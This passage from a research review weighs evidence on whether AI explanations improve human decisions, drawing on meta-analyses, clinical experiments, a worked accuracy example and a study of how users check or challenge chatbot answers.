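| Output only, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Output only, feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Output only, similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
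| Output only, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

(Feature attribution shows which inputs counted most, as a heat map does.)

The comparison with no support included about 4,600 people, and the comparison with the output alone included about 7,700. The comparisons draw on partly different studies, so subtracting one result from the other would not give the exact effect of the output. But the gap between the results is large enough to suggest that most of the benefit comes from the output.

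The extra benefit of explanations is statistically significant across all studies, but this result depends partly on studies at high risk of bias. Without them, the SMD falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (p = 0.06). The remaining studies are compatible with no benefit, but also with an SMD of 0.09. Haag found no sign of publication bias, the tendency to publish favourable results more often than unfavourable ones.

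The differences between types of explanation were not significant (p = 0.49). Haag concludes that the type does not systematically affect performance, but the wide intervals for examples and counterfactuals are compatible with moderate differences in either direction. None of the three types includes the written reasons that language models now produce. Some of the output-only groups also saw a confidence score, so the 0.09 partly reflects what explanations add to a confidence score.

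### People and AI compared with the better of the two

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked whether people and AI together do better than either alone. They analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. There are more effect sizes than experiments because one experiment can test several displays or report several measures.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

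Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected these results, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give them less attention. The evidence does not fully support that advice, because the analysis compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and these could also have differed in tasks, participants and models. Haag's comparisons between groups in the same experiment are a better test of the effect of explanations.

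In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found a possible reason for the poor results. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases in which participants never learned the right answers, so they had little chance to discover when to trust the AI.

When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and the model together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. That estimate rests on 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback.

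None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so something else about them may explain the difference. Feedback alone is clearly not enough to make explanations help. Studies by Bansal and colleagues and by Alufaisan and colleagues both told participants after every case whether they were right, yet explanations brought no significant gain in either.

The newest meta-analysis covers generative AI, such as chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers and extract 1,955 effect sizes. As before, people with AI did better overall than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

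Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002), but those gains are not measured against the output alone. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and did not adjust it for the number of factors they tested. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people working alone, which can be a sign that unfavourable results went unpublished.

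### What an average near zero can hide

An explanation can change many decisions without changing users' average accuracy. If a model is right 84% of the time, a 2-point rise in users' agreement with its right outputs adds 1.68 points to their accuracy, and a 10.5-point rise in agreement with its wrong outputs cancels that gain. Marusich and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the written reasons in their study.

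Effects also differ between tasks. Cohen and colleagues found that written explanations helped students with logic questions but not with visual puzzles, so an average of the two results would not describe the effect on either task.

Differences between users are harder to establish. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well, for an average gain of 2.8 points. Each judged only 16 images, so some scores would have risen and others fallen by chance even if the explanations had helped everyone equally.

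Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) collected more data on each person in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation added. The explanation compared parts of the image with images the model had seen in training. Average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and then to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second drop was not significant.

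Some clinicians did worse with the explanations, and reliance on the model rose for some and fell for others. One agreed with the model in 49% of cases before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful were more likely to improve, but nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Since everyone saw the explanations last, practice or tiredness may account for some of the changes.

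Reviews that count favourable studies can be more misleading than an average. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies, many of which compared clinicians' accuracy before and after they received help. In one, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the clinicians received the AI's output as well as an explanation.

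The count is less favourable when AI with explanations is compared with AI that gives none. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and reduced it in two. This count still gives small and large studies equal weight.

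### From experiments to ordinary use

Many participants in these experiments were paid online workers with little at stake. Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus of 5 cents for each review judged correctly, plus up to a dollar for high overall accuracy. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people overrelied on the model less when they could earn more. Professionals with more at stake might therefore examine explanations more carefully, though they might also have less time to do so.

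Experiments with professionals are often artificial too. Of the 45 studies of clinicians that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers wrote the "AI" advice themselves. The tasks also tend to have few possible answers, so a clinician who notices an error is more likely to find the right answer than they would be in a clinic.

The models in older experiments are also out of date. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found no software that could write reasonable explanations for LSAT questions, so they adapted arguments from a test-preparation book. These arguments brought no significant gain over a confidence score. But in the recent experiment by Cohen and colleagues, ChatGPT-5's explanations greatly improved students' accuracy on LSAT questions. Although the two experiments had different participants and comparison groups, the contrast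 is a good reason not to apply the older averages to current language models.

Researchers also need plenty of wrong outputs to study how people react to them. If a model is right 99% of the time and each participant judges 50 cases, participants will see an average of only 0.5 wrong outputs each. In Bansal and colleagues' study, each participant saw eight wrong outputs in 50 reviews.

The accuracy formula shows how much this choice can affect the conclusion. Suppose that an explanation raises agreement with right outputs by 3 percentage points, and agreement with wrong outputs by 9 points, from 40% to 49%. (The figures are invented.) If users react in the same way to every model, these are the changes in 10,000 two-option decisions:

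| Model accuracy | Extra right outputs accepted | Extra wrong outputs accepted | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 195 | 315 | −120 |
| 75% | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| 90% | 270 | 90 | +180 |
| 99% | 297 | 9 | +288 |

On average, the explanation harms users' judgement when the model is less than 75% accurate and helps when it is more accurate. In the dermatology trial, the break-even point between written reasons and the output with confidence was about 58%. The average gain grows as errors become rarer, but users get no better at catching the errors that remain. At 99% accuracy, they catch 51 of every 100 wrong outputs with the explanation, compared with 60 without it.

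Doctors employed to catch the model's mistakes would catch 15% fewer of them when shown the explanation. If the model is 99% accurate, the explanation does more harm than good when accepting a wrong output is more than 33 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That could be true if the first mistake means missing a melanoma and the second means an unnecessary biopsy.

Users' reactions probably depend on how well the model performs. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, people switched to a model's predictions much more often after seeing it perform well. Users of a 99% accurate model might accept nearly all of its errors even without an explanation, in which case adding one could do little further harm. Experiments in which a quarter or half of the outputs are wrong can't show whether this happens.

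### How people question chatbots in real conversations

Records of ordinary chatbot use are in some ways less artificial than experiments. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations. People had publicly shared some of these conversations from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity. The rest came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to have theirs collected.

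A language model sorted the users' messages. A message counted as *checking* if it asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", and as *challenging* if it disputed the answer or proposed a correction. A message counted as *accepting* if the user carried on without doing either. Biswas and Lin set aside messages that did not respond to a claim or recommendation the user could have checked.

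Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 messages. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five of these messages, users questioned at least about 71% of answers. Conversations this sceptical made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task.

References to supporting evidence were much more common in answers than ways to check it. Software that searched for references to research, reports or experts found them in 31.9% of answers, while only 1.33% contained a web address. A small manual check suggested that about a third of the detected references were false positives, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%.

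The figures come from saved records that don't include everything users saw, so the second figure may be too low. In the Perplexity records, 39.8% of the answers with citation-like wording had no link or source attached, though users may have seen one on the screen.

When a chatbot's answer expressed uncertainty, users were 10% more likely to check it and 4% more likely to challenge it, relative to accepting it. In conversations about technical help, they were more likely to check uncertain answers but less likely to challenge them. These associations don't show that hedging makes people check, because chatbots may hedge most on questions that users already find doubtful.

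The features of an answer also predicted whether users would accept, check or challenge it barely better than chance (AUC 0.55). The type of task, the user's purpose and the position in the conversation were slightly better predictors (AUC 0.59).

Biswas and Lin did not assess which answers were correct, so we can't tell from the records whether people relied on the right ones. A scrutiny rate of 28.7% could be too low if many of the accepted answers were wrong, or higher than necessary if most were right. The rate also leaves out checking outside the chat, so a user who opened a source, found that it supported the answer and carried on would count as accepting, just like a user who never checked. The analysis excludes people who left without replying.

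The labels are uncertain too. One reviewer agreed with 89% of the messages labelled as checking and 92% of those labelled as challenging, but nobody measured how many such messages the language model missed. People who share or donate their conversations may also differ from other users. To find out whether a hedge or a link improves reliance in ordinary use, researchers would have to vary it at random and check which answers were right.
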